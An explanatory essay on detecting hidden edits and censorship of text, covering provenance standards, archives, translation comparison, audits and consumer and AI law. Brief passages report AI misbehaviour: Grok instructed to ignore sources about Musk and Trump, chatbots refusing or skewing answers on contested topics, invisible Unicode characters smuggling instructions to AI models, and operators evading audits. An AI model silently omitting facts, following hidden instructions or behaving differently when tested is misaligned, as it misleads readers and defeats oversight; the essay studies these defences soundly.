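Camera makers, software companies and news organisations have built a more detailed system on top of signatures. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on earlier projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes an open standard called Content Credentials. Software that follows it gives a file a manifest, a set of signed statements about the file's origin, later edits and any use of AI. Leica sold the first consumer camera to do this in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) explains that everyone who modifies the file signs with their own key, so an intact manifest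 lets readers trace the changes from one party to the next.

A hash in the manifest ties it to the file. The manifest is usually stored inside the file, so the hash has to skip the part that holds the manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard for leaving such parts unprotected. It also points out that the specifications promise only that software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.

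Neither promise covers whether the content is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that readers still have to decide how far they trust the signer. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), an attacker can also remove a manifest and attach a new one with different statements. If a ministry signed its own version of the article about the miners, the credentials would be valid and would help only readers who noticed the ministry's name.

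Text is harder to protect than photographs. Researchers studying AI-written propaganda warned in 2023 that provenance standards can track files but not raw text, which people copy between files without leaving a record. They thought authenticating text widely would require radical changes to internet protocols, perhaps including HTTP.

C2PA has since tried to work around this problem. In February it announced that version 2.3 of its standard supports plain text documents, and that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials (C2PA, 2026). That figure covers every type of file, so it doesn't show that many texts carry credentials. Version 2.4 has three methods for text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can hold or link to the manifest in its code, structured text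 such as source code can hold it in a comment, and plain text can carry it as invisible characters.

The invisible characters belong to Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number. Unicode includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally choose between two forms of the preceding character. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA's scheme writes each byte of the manifest as one of these selectors. A 2,000-byte manifest becomes roughly 2,000 invisible characters. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a software library, software checks the text by removing the invisible characters, putting the visible ones into a standard form and computing their hash.

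This lets the credentials survive copying and pasting, but mainly when people copy the whole text. Someone who copies one paragraph will either leave the manifest behind or take one whose hash no longer matches. According to the library's documentation, the specification allows the method only when no other is feasible.

The scheme may not last. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee that the scheme breaks the rules for variation selectors, and suggested that labelling duties in European law may have rushed C2PA. In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software should display misplaced selectors as missing characters, because attackers can use them to hide information from people or smuggle instructions to AI models. Under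 that rule, an article with a hidden manifest could end in a long row of empty boxes. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* page describes revised wording on these sequences and on what software must do to comply.

A publisher can also keep the manifest outside the text. C2PA's guidance for version 2.3 still lists text among the formats that can't hold a manifest, and recommends a separate repository for them. The web server can point to the repository in an HTTP header, a line of information sent with the page. This uses an existing header and is closer to what the researchers had in mind in 2023, but the pointer is lost when somebody copies the text to another site.

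Credentials often don't reach the reader because social media platforms routinely remove them when people upload files, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes. C2PA therefore lets software look up a lost manifest by a watermark or by a fingerprint that also recognises near-copies. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tests this approach for images, sound and video, but not for text.

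A page's lack of credentials will be weak evidence of tampering until most honest publishers use them. Suppose that 1% of pages contain a censor's edits and none of those has valid credentials. If 5% of the other pages have them, a page without credentials has about a 1.05% chance of being altered. If 95% of the other pages have them, the chance is about 17%.

When people read the original article directly, C2PA adds a history of the content to what a simple signature provides. If they read a rewritten version, C2PA depends on the rewriting service's cooperation, because a summariser would have to sign its own manifest and name the article it used. An honest service might do this, but a censor could omit the manifest or describe the edit as "shortened for length".

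### A web that declares its sources

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose making such declarations a standard part of web content. They expect AI agents, which browse and act on people's behalf, to become the main readers of the web, and they worry that models will increasingly build on other models' output. They designed the Agent Text Markup Language (ATML), a format that publishers would offer alongside ordinary web pages. An ATML document names its author and whoever commissioned it, lists the sources it derives from, and declares one of four levels of human oversight:

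- **Level 0:** a model wrote the text and nobody reviewed it.
- **Level 1:** a model wrote the text, and a person edited it and took responsibility.
- **Level 2:** a person wrote the text with help from AI.
- **Level 3:** a person wrote the text without AI.

A certificate based on C2PA would hold the publisher's identity, the declared level, a hash of the main text and references to the sources, which would each have their own certificate. An agent could follow these references from a summary to an article and then to the article's sources, and give less weight to a chain that never reaches a human author.

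This would make silent omissions easier to find. If a summary pointed to the exact article it came from, a reader's software could fetch the article and look for the miners. Naming whoever commissioned a text could also expose some reputation laundering, such as a glowing kettle review that the kettle's maker paid for.

However, the levels measure human involvement, which is a poor guide to honesty. Bandara and colleagues want agents to give the most weight to level 3 and the least to level 0. An agent that followed this advice would give more weight to an official's account of the "accident" at the mine, written without AI, than to an accurate machine summary of the newspaper's report.

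Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a publisher can sign a false declaration. They argue that the signature would tie the lie to its author, and that an authority could revoke the keys of publishers who lie systematically. But a government could pressure that authority to revoke a critic's key, and a witness who must stay anonymous couldn't safely sign with a verified identity.

Separate formats for people and agents also create a new opportunity for manipulation, since a publisher could sign a milder version for agents than the one it shows to people. Bandara and colleagues present a design rather than a trial. They place the full certificate system in the last of three phases, which would need formal work by web standards bodies.

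### Archives and public logs

An archive saves dated copies of a page. If Monday's copy mentions the miners and Friday's doesn't, somebody removed the mention in between. Dated copies have the best record of any defence in the known cases, because Tiffert's printed journals and Wikipedia's page histories both revealed real edits.

A public log takes up less space because it stores only hashes and dates. It can work like this:

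1. The publisher computes a hash of each new version of an article and sends it to the log.
2. The log adds this hash to the end of its list. It then combines the new entry with the previous running hash to produce a new running hash.
3. Independent observers save the running hash at regular intervals.

Changing or deleting an old entry would change every running hash after it, and the observers would notice the mismatch. Browsers already use a more elaborate version of this method to catch fraudulent website certificates. C2PA's guidance describes a related tool, a trusted time-stamp that proves a file and its manifest existed at a particular time. A log or time-stamp can reveal that a text changed, but finding out how it changed requires a saved copy of the earlier version.

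An archive can easily miss a short-lived edit. If it saves a page once a week, it has about a 29% chance of catching a change that lasts two days. A log would record the change at once, but only if the publisher reported it.

Pages that differ between readers are a more serious problem. Suppose a site shows an edited article to 5% of visitors, chosen at random. One saved copy has a 5% chance of containing the edit. The chance that at least one copy contains it rises to 40% with ten copies and 95% with sixty. These figures hold only if the site treats the archive as an ordinary visitor. A site can recognise a well-known archive and send it the unedited version every time, or show the edit only to logged-in readers in one country.

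Readers could instead compare their own copies, using a browser extension that hashes an article's main text and checks the result against other readers' hashes. The extension would have to ignore advertisements and recommended links, which legitimately vary between readers. It would also create a record of what people read, which could endanger the readers who most need protection from a censor.

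Under a stricter approach, browsers would warn readers about any article whose hash isn't in a public log. A publisher could still write 40 variants, but it would have to register all 40, and anyone could count them. The rule would most benefit articles that reach readers without passing through a rewriting layer.

When a rewriting layer alters an article on its way to the reader, the archive holds only the original, which the reader never saw. Archiving chatbot answers helps only a little, because their wording varies even without manipulation. Recording the operator's instructions is more promising. The instruction for Grok to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump was fixed text, so dated public copies of the system prompt would have shown when it appeared.

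### Finding cuts in translated books

People can compare a few paragraphs by eye, but checking a whole translated book takes a great deal of work from someone who reads both languages. Streisand and colleagues automated most of this work for Chinese editions of foreign books in 2023:

1. Google's translation service turns the Chinese text back into English.
2. The program splits the original and the back-translation into paragraphs.
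3. A model turns each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then scores the similarity of every original paragraph to every translated one, with 1 as the closest match.
4. The program rules out pairs below a chosen threshold. From the rest, it picks the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, using each paragraph only once.
5. It repeats the process for the sentences within each matched pair of paragraphs.
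6. It marks sentences without a partner as possibly cut and sentences with a weak match as possibly altered. A person then checks the marked passages.

An invented example with three original paragraphs and two translated ones illustrates why the program considers all the pairs together.

| | Translated A | Translated B |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Original 2 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Original 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

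A simpler program might take the best match first and pair original 1 with A, leaving only B for original 2. With a threshold of 0.5, it would then wrongly report original 2 as missing. Pairing original 1 with B and original 2 with A gives the highest total, 1.62, and leaves only original 3 as a possible cut.

Streisand and colleagues applied their method to one chapter of *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction* by Sabina Knight. They found that the Chinese edition lacked 31 sentences, including all those in 5 missing paragraphs. It also had one word cut and another altered.

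| Subject | Paragraphs cut | Sentences cut |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Xingjian, winner of the 2000 Nobel Prize in Literature | 2 | 14 |
| The Cultural Revolution | 1 | 6 |
| The Tiananmen massacre | 1 | 4 |
| The trade in blood plasma in Henan province | 0 | 3 |
| Mao Zedong | 1 | 2 |
| The Great Leap Forward | 0 | 1 |
| Book censorship | 0 | 1 |

*Cuts in one translated chapter, from Streisand and colleagues.*

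A sentence on two subjects counts twice, so there may be slightly fewer than 31 different sentences. The pattern makes it hard to believe that the translator was just saving space, although the table includes only cuts that the researchers judged to be censorship. We can't tell from the comparison who ordered the cuts. Publishers often make them in advance because they can lose the right to publish over an offending book.

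The method is known to raise false warnings when a translator splits a sentence, because it matches sentences one to one. If "wear whatever you want, don't wait until you are my age" becomes two sentences, the program pairs the original with the first half and wrongly marks the second half as missing. Streisand and colleagues propose joining an unmatched sentence to its neighbour and measuring the similarity again. If the score rises, the two probably belong together and the program can drop the warning. They leave this fix to future work and give no results for it.

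One chapter is also too small a sample to establish how often the method fails. A person checks only the passages that the program flags, so any cut the program misses goes unnoticed. The program is most likely to miss small edits. Changing "killed" to "injured" alters one word in a long sentence, so the two sentences' vectors may remain very similar. A higher similarity threshold would catch more of these changes but would also flag more faithful paraphrases.

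False alarms may still be manageable. If the program wrongly marked 2% of a book's 5,000 sentences, a person would have 100 extra passages to check. At a minute each, that would take less than two hours, far less than reading both editions side by side.

Streisand and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a short passage and its censored translation, and asked whether any sentence was missing. Its reply identified the omission and gave censorship and a wish for brevity as possible explanations. This was a single conversation with an early version, and the question was leading. Current models can compare much longer texts. A careful test would also include complete translations, to measure how often the model reports omissions that aren't there.

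The researchers published the two versions of the chapter side by side on a website, with the cuts marked in yellow, hoping to trigger the Streisand effect. That one comparison was enough for every buyer of the Chinese edition, but if a rewriting layer tailored the book to each reader, every reader would need to compare their own copy with the original.

The same approach should work for a browser that simplifies an article sentence by sentence, or for the translation services that silently drop sentences about Chinese leaders. It works badly for summaries, because the program would mark nearly everything as cut. Checking a summary would require a list of important facts from the original, or a second summary from an independent model. For content that exists only in generated form, the program has no original to compare against.

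### Verifying how a model produced an answer

For a generated answer, the most an operator can offer is evidence about how its system produced the text.

| What the operator provides | What it would establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A signed prompt | Nobody has changed the prompt since the operator signed it | The prompt may leave out the miners |
| The exact model, prompt and random seed | Others can generate the answer again and compare | The same omission appears every time |
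| Proof of which model ran | The stated model produced this answer from this input | The model may have learned from censored text |

Signing the prompt would be natural in the Small World Web, where servers store prompts instead of finished paragraphs. The signature would reveal any change made to the prompt in transit. But if the publisher had already reduced the article to "miners, three dead, accident" before signing, the signature would protect the censored version.

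A stronger defence is to fix the model and the seed. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and the seed is the number the computer uses to generate those random choices. With the same model, settings, prompt and seed, another computer should produce the same text, so anyone could check whether the publisher had altered the model's answer. In practice, processors can round numbers slightly differently, which can change one word and then everything after it. The checker also needs a copy of the model, which many companies keep private.

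A dishonest publisher could also try different seeds until the model gives the answer it wants. If a model leaves out the police shooting in 30% of its answers, the publisher would find a seed that omits it after about three attempts on average, and the published answer would pass every check. To prevent this, the system could take the seed from a public random draw held after the publisher has signed the prompt.

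Proof of which model ran matters because an operator could advertise one model and secretly use another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "computational integrity" for assurance that an output came from the stated program and input. One way to provide it is a trusted execution environment, an isolated area in some processors that can certify what it ran. The operator can also supply a mathematical proof, and checking it usually takes far less work than repeating the computation. A third option is a blockchain, where a group of computers agrees on the result.

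Similar tools can prove that a program fetched data from a particular website. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the proof shows which site a weather report came from but not whether it rained. A chatbot could therefore prove that it read a certain page about kettles and still recommend a made-up brand that somebody planted there.

Trusted hardware can also keep part of the input secret. An operator could use it to prove that every user's question went to the model with the same hidden instructions. That would rule out special treatment for particular readers, but the operator could still use the hidden instructions to make the model omit the miners for everyone.

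These methods cannot show that a model is fair, but they would make audits more useful. If a proof covered both the model and its instructions, an auditor who had tested the model through a programming interface could tell whether the results also apply to the public app.

### Why AI detectors don't help

Detectors of AI-written text look for signs that a model produced the words. The same model may write both an honest simplification and a censored one, so a detector would flag both. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a model's provider adds to its output, have the same limitation. Paraphrasing also easily defeats one common text watermark, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, and a censor who runs the model could leave the watermark out.

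A detector can also miss a small edit because a person wrote nearly all the words. *WikipediaBot* (Sharevski and Jachim, 2020) demonstrated this before ChatGPT existed. Sharevski and Jachim had already built a browser extension that changed words in debates on Facebook and Twitter, for example by replacing the hashtag #chinavirus with #covid19. WikipediaBot could create accounts and edit Wikipedia articles, though a person still had to solve the sign-up CAPTCHAs.

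The program chose replacement words with a Markov chain, a simple statistical method that predicts a word from the ones before it. Sharevski and Jachim trained it on 19 Wikipedia articles about Chinese history and set it to replace every spelling of "Uyghur" in a passage about the repression of Uyghurs. The rewritten passage described the repression of "the Manchus" instead. Sharevski and Jachim did not post any of the edits on Wikipedia.

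They then used GLTR, a detector that highlights how predictable each word is to a language model, to examine a version in which "Han" replaced "Uyghur". At a glance, the text appeared human-written. GLTR was right about nearly every word, but it did not show that the passage now named the wrong ethnic group.

This was one example with one early detector, and no readers took part. The program also made mistakes that a careful editor would have noticed, such as "Xinjiang War Autonomous Region". A modern language model would avoid such mistakes, making the edit harder to spot.

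Sharevski and Jachim suggested stronger checks on new accounts. They also suggested that editors compare an article with an earlier copy to find the changes. Editors could then search related articles for the inserted phrases to work out where the program had learned them and which words it was targeting.

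## Audits, disclosure duties and law as defences

A reader usually sees one answer to a question, but an auditor can ask for hundreds. If an edit affects a share *q* of a service's answers, the probability that *m* independent queries meet it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If an edit affects 1% of answers, an audit has a 63% chance of detecting it with 100 queries and a 95% chance with 300. A clean result from 300 queries is limited evidence, because an edit that affects one answer in 200 would go undetected about 22% of the time.

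The formula also assumes that the queries are a random sample of what people ask. An auditor who tests narrow subjects on which somebody has a motive to alter content may need far fewer queries.

An auditor may see an edited summary without recognising the edit, because a kettle summary that omits the overheating looks like any other competent summary. If an auditor recognises only one edit in five, edits in 1% of summaries are as hard to find as edits in 0.2% would be for an auditor who recognised every one. The chance of finding at least one edit with 300 queries drops from 95% to 45%, and raising it back to 95% takes about 1,500 queries.

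Edits aimed at particular readers are even harder to detect. Suppose an operator alters half of the answers it gives to people in one city, who make up 2% of its users. The altered answers are 1% of the total, but an auditor who connects from abroad will never receive one, however many queries they send. An auditor with ordinary accounts in that city needs only five queries for a 97% chance of receiving at least one.

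For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers queried ten models from an Australian internet address, through Google's and Microsoft's commercial interfaces. This revealed the higher refusal rate for criticism of repressive governments, but it couldn't reveal an instruction that a phone maker adds to its own app in Thailand.

An operator may also recognise the auditor and behave well during the test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test. Volunteers could get around this by donating the answers they receive in everyday use, but this carries the same privacy risk as comparing readers' copies of a page.

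### Proposals for disclosure and choice

Audits take time, and most readers will never see the results. Several proposed measures would therefore give readers a warning or an alternative as they read. The value of these measures depends on who has to comply and whether the measures still work when a government has ordered the edit.

| Proposal | Who must comply | If a state orders the edit |
|---|---|---|
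| Publish system prompts | The company that runs the chatbot or summariser | The state can forbid publication, or the company can move the edit into a filter or the model's training |
| Give notice when text is removed or changed | The operator of the rewriting layer | A secrecy order can ban the notice as well |
| Link to the source beside every summary | The operator of the summariser | The link fails if the state also blocks the source |
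| Give researchers access | The company, usually under a regulator's supervision | The state can deny access, leaving only tests from outside |
| Offer a choice of models | Makers of browsers, phones and apps | The order may bind every licensed model, so only a foreign or local one helps |
| Let readers set the rewriting rules | The maker of the rewriting tool | The state can demand a hidden rule that overrides the reader's |

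Publishing system prompts has already worked once, when users found Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, but edits can also originate outside the prompt. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a report for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) sent chatbots 28 requests about contested topics. OpenAI's tool for checking whether text complies with its policies flagged one of them, yet ChatGPT refused eight, so the published rules evidently didn't explain everything the chatbot did. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025), a later study of eight companies, found that none disclosed its training data or the process that rewards a model for some answers over others. A published prompt would not reveal an omission that a model learned from either.

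The Oversight Board makes the most detailed proposal for notices. It wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure has influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. Companies would also publish the government requests they receive and their policy for handling demands that conflict with human rights law.

Such a notice has to come from the operator's records, because a model's own explanation is unreliable. Some models in the Board's tests cited a policy against criticising named leaders but did not apply it to Donald Trump. The proposal also works only for edits the operator knows about. If a model leaves out the striking miners because its training data did, the operator has no record of a decision that it could disclose.

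A link to the source is simpler, and it works even if nobody knows why a fact is missing, but it must lead to the exact text the model used. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that a chatbot may cite a page that merely repeats the original source, misrepresent a page's contents, or invent a source. Readers must also be willing to click the link. Sadeddine and colleagues expect people to dismiss general warnings about AI much as they dismiss cookie banners.

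The writers' organisation PEN America puts more weight on outside scrutiny. In 2023, its *Speech in the Machine* recommended that regulators secure researchers' access to algorithms and data sources, and publish the results of any audits a government requires. It also recommended that companies voluntarily publish their own audits and let people appeal against automated decisions. An appeal would help a customer whose review a shop has removed, but it would do less for shoppers who read the summary, because they don't know there is anything to appeal against.

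A choice of models would partly make up for each chatbot giving only a single answer. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama worry that this choice means little when all the large companies adopt similar restrictions. Rankings could help people choose. In the 2025 study, xAI's Grok 4 ranked first for its willingness to discuss contested topics, and Alibaba's Qwen3 ranked last because it systematically refused the researchers' requests. However, a model that answers everything but leaves out the miners without any indication would also rank well. The study found that outright refusals had become rare, but it also found modest evidence that models sometimes argue against the position they have been asked to present.

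### Rewriting rules set by the reader

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama suggest that companies could let users decide what kinds of content they want to see, instead of banning some kinds for everyone. If rewriting tools worked this way, readers would write the instructions. A reader might ask for short sentences and hidden insults, but forbid the tool from removing names, numbers, reasons or safety warnings. A shopper could require every summary to mention reports of fire or injury, however few customers made them.

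Most chatbots give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, so for this to work, the tool would have to put the reader's rules first or display any instruction that overrides them. It should also list its deletions and offer a button that restores the original page. The reader can then test it with an article they already know. If the sentence about the miners disappears even though the rules require the tool to keep reasons, something other than those rules is controlling the output.

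Defaults are a weak point because many people will never change them, so whoever writes the default rules will decide what most readers see. Schools, employers and parents may also set rules for other people, like the imagined school district that removes scenes from its pupils' e-books.

Readers may also choose rules that protect them from unwelcome facts. A person who tells a browser to remove all criticism of a favourite politician has created a private echo chamber but has not been deceived. This is a concern for public debate, but it justifies a legal ban much less than a hidden edit by someone else does.

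### Consumer law on reviews and summaries

Existing laws cover some hidden edits. Two examples show where they apply. In the first, a shop's AI summary leaves out the 30 reports that a kettle overheats. In the second, a browser's summary of a newspaper article about banned novels leaves out the novel *The Orchard Ledger*.

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials has been in force since October 2024. It prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including those written by AI, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. A business also may not give the impression that its site shows most or all of the reviews it received if it is hiding some because of their low ratings or negative tone. Each knowing violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000.

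The rule fits the kettle case badly. All 30 complaints are still on the page, so the shop hasn't suppressed them, and the summary is probably not a "consumer review" because no customer wrote it. The general American ban on deceptive business practices fits better because it covers omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important, such as a risk of fire. But the Commission usually can't obtain a fine for a first violation of that ban, so it is a weaker deterrent than the rule on reviews.

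British law deals with summaries more directly. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, bans fake reviews and the misleading publication of genuine ones. It applies the same standard to "consumer review information", defined as information derived from or influenced by reviews. An AI summary of reviews clearly meets that definition. The shop must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent misleading information, so it could be at fault even if nobody intended the omission. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

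The European Commission (2026) notes in its guidelines on AI transparency that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. The directive counts risks among those characteristics and also bans traders from misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote a product. A regulator would have a good case against a shop that leaves out a kettle's overheating problem to sell more kettles. The case is less clear against an independent chatbot that makes the same omission but earns nothing from the sale.

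Consumer law gives much less protection to the reader of the article about banned novels, because the browser isn't selling the novels or describing a product. Its maker might still break the law by advertising "complete and neutral" summaries while secretly removing banned titles, because that would mislead customers about the browser itself. A maker that promised nothing would be at less legal risk. These laws regulate traders, so they wouldn't apply to a ministry that ordered the edit.

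### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose that AI produced a text, but not what the AI left out. Under Article 50, providers, who develop AI systems or put their names on them, must add a machine-readable mark to synthetic text. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must visibly disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest.

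These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July. This amendment postponed several other parts of the Act, but for marking it gave extra time only to older systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Both old and new systems must now mark their output.

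The Commission's guidelines treat AI summaries, and paraphrases that go beyond correcting grammar and polishing style, as changes of meaning that require a mark. So the provider must mark both the kettle summary and the article summary. But the mark, like an AI detector, doesn't distinguish honest summaries from censored ones. It also doesn't have to identify the source text or list any changes, and the guidelines state explicitly that providers need not keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

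Readers may never see the mark either, because it is meant for software. Providers must make a detection tool available to anyone who wants to check a text. Under the guidelines, a person's "first exposure" to the information is when they decide to verify a text and open the tool. Someone who trusts the kettle summary has no reason to check it.

The visible disclosure duty for deployers has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) words this condition as "without human review or editorial control". The exception makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI to draft a story and then checks it, but a censor's editor could also avoid the label by approving the removal of *The Orchard Ledger*. Even without human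 review, the duty probably doesn't cover a summary that a browser produces for one person, because nobody has published it to the public.

The guidelines count AI translations as minor alterations that need no mark, on the assumption that they preserve the meaning. A translation that silently drops two sentences about a political leader changes the meaning, so it should lose the exemption. But readers wouldn't know that a mark was missing until they found the omission.

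Software can also omit text without generating any. The guidelines exclude systems that only reproduce, select or arrange existing content, such as a recommendation system that ranks articles. A reading app that displays five of an article's six paragraphs word for word could plausibly fall under the same exclusion.

The Act covers tools like WebPerceptor. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, but the tool's provider must still mark its output, even if the tool is open source. Text that passes only between machines is exempt. If one shopping agent sends another a kettle summary that leaves out the overheating, nobody has to mark it unless a person is meant to read it.

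California's AI Transparency Act, which Sadeddine and colleagues compare with the European rules, wouldn't help in either case because its marking duties apply to images, video and audio, but not to text.

### Platforms' reasons and risk assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a notice of removal. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes, blocks or demotes something a user posted must give that user a clear statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual basis, any use of automation and how to appeal. All but small online platforms also send their statements to a public database that researchers can search.

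The 30 kettle reviewers would be entitled to these statements if the shop deleted their reviews, but not if it kept the reviews and changed only the summary. Even after a deletion, other shoppers would not see the statement, because it goes to the reviewer. In the second case, the newspaper's article is still on the newspaper's own website, and the browser has not removed anything it hosted.

Under this Act, a state order leaves more of a record than a private decision to edit a summary. When an authority orders an online service to act against illegal content, the order must give its legal basis and explain how to challenge it. The service must normally inform the user whose content is affected. But these provisions concern particular items of content that the authority considers illegal, so they don't give the newspaper a right to know about a government's private request to a browser company.

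The duties of the largest services are a better way to deal with the missing book. Once the Commission has designated them, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to freedom of expression and civic debate. They also undergo independent audits, and approved researchers can request their data. If a search engine's summaries regularly left out banned books, its operator would have difficulty explaining why this isn't such a risk.

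Sadeddine and colleagues think a language model used for search may well count as a search engine under the Act, and note that OpenAI appears to have treated ChatGPT's search feature as one. A browser's summary button is harder to classify, because it works on a page the reader has already found. Smaller services have none of these extra duties. Sadeddine and colleagues also warn that penalties may come too late to change a market, and that tensions with the United States could discourage the EU from imposing them.

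### Chinese rules that require the edit

In China, the law can require the omissions that a disclosure duty is supposed to reveal. According to PEN America, the generative AI rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China completed in July 2023 require "core socialist values", forbid content that threatens state power or the social order, and hold the provider responsible. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked China last of six jurisdictions for protecting free speech in generative AI, partly because providers have to censor in advance.

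If *The Orchard Ledger* were banned in China, a company would be obeying the law by removing it from the article summary and taking a risk by mentioning it. Under a 2024 technical standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit protects users from needless refusals, but it may also encourage companies to replace conspicuous refusals with smooth answers that avoid the forbidden fact.

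Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated content, with visible labels in many cases and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A summary that leaves out the banned novel could therefore carry an accurate AI label. This is probably the clearest evidence that disclosing the use of AI does little to prevent censorship.

China's e-commerce law gives the kettle's customers more protection. It forbids platforms to delete consumers' reviews of goods, with fines of up to 500,000 yuan. But as in the United States, it isn't clear that a ban on deletion covers a summary that leaves every review in place.

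### Edits worth protecting

A law that treated every hidden change as censorship would do much harm. Translators change nearly every word of a text. A tool that simplifies a page for someone with a learning disability has to leave things out, and a court that publishes a judgment may replace a child's name with initials. A shop has good reason to remove a review that contains a customer's home address. The American rule on reviews allows shops to remove such reviews, as well as abusive or irrelevant ones, as long as they apply the same criteria to praise and criticism.

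Notices also have drawbacks. If a tool simplified 30 of the 40 sentences in an article and each change triggered a notice, the reader would soon stop looking at them and could easily miss the one that mattered, about the deleted miners. A more useful notice would ignore changes of wording and list only missing names, numbers, causes and warnings. But somebody would have to decide which omissions count, and software would sometimes make mistakes.

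In the United States, compulsory disclosure can also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to explain why a summary omits a book might meet the same objection. A duty to link to the article would be easier to defend, because companies would have to state only a fact, not an opinion. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who criticise companies for restricting too much, accept that the companies have free-speech rights.

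PEN America adds that governments may use fear of AI as an excuse to control expression. Even a reasonable-sounding ban on "misleading summaries" could let a ministry decide which summaries mislead, and a ministry that wants the miners forgotten could then prosecute a newspaper for mentioning them. PEN America sees less danger in applying existing laws, such as those against deceiving consumers, and wants any new rules to be open to regular revision. On that view, the kettle case needs little new law beyond making clear, as Britain has, that a summary of reviews must not mislead. The banned book case calls for more caution, and for duties that let readers compare texts without giving officials the power to judge them.

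Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama borrow a test from the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad that could separate many acceptable edits from excessive ones. A company should first look for ways to achieve a legitimate aim without interfering with speech. If it must interfere, it should choose the least intrusive method and show that it works. For insults in a comment section, this might mean hiding them behind a button instead of rewriting the comments to sound polite, because rewriting would give readers a false idea of what people had written.

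In a less obvious example from their own tests, they asked the chatbot Pi why some people oppose transgender women's participation in women's tournaments. Its answer used 55 words to present those people's arguments and 92 to rebut them. Some readers would want the rebuttal, and others would feel that Pi had avoided their question. Both groups could use the answer if it clearly separated the arguments from the rebuttal. Blending the rebuttal into the arguments would misrepresent the people who hold them.

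Rules that rely on access to the original are hardest to apply to private information. If a newspaper removes a witness's name because the witness has received threats, linking to the earlier version would expose the name. The newspaper can still state that it removed a name for safety reasons, and an independent auditor could compare the two versions in confidence. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would know that the newspaper had edited the article.
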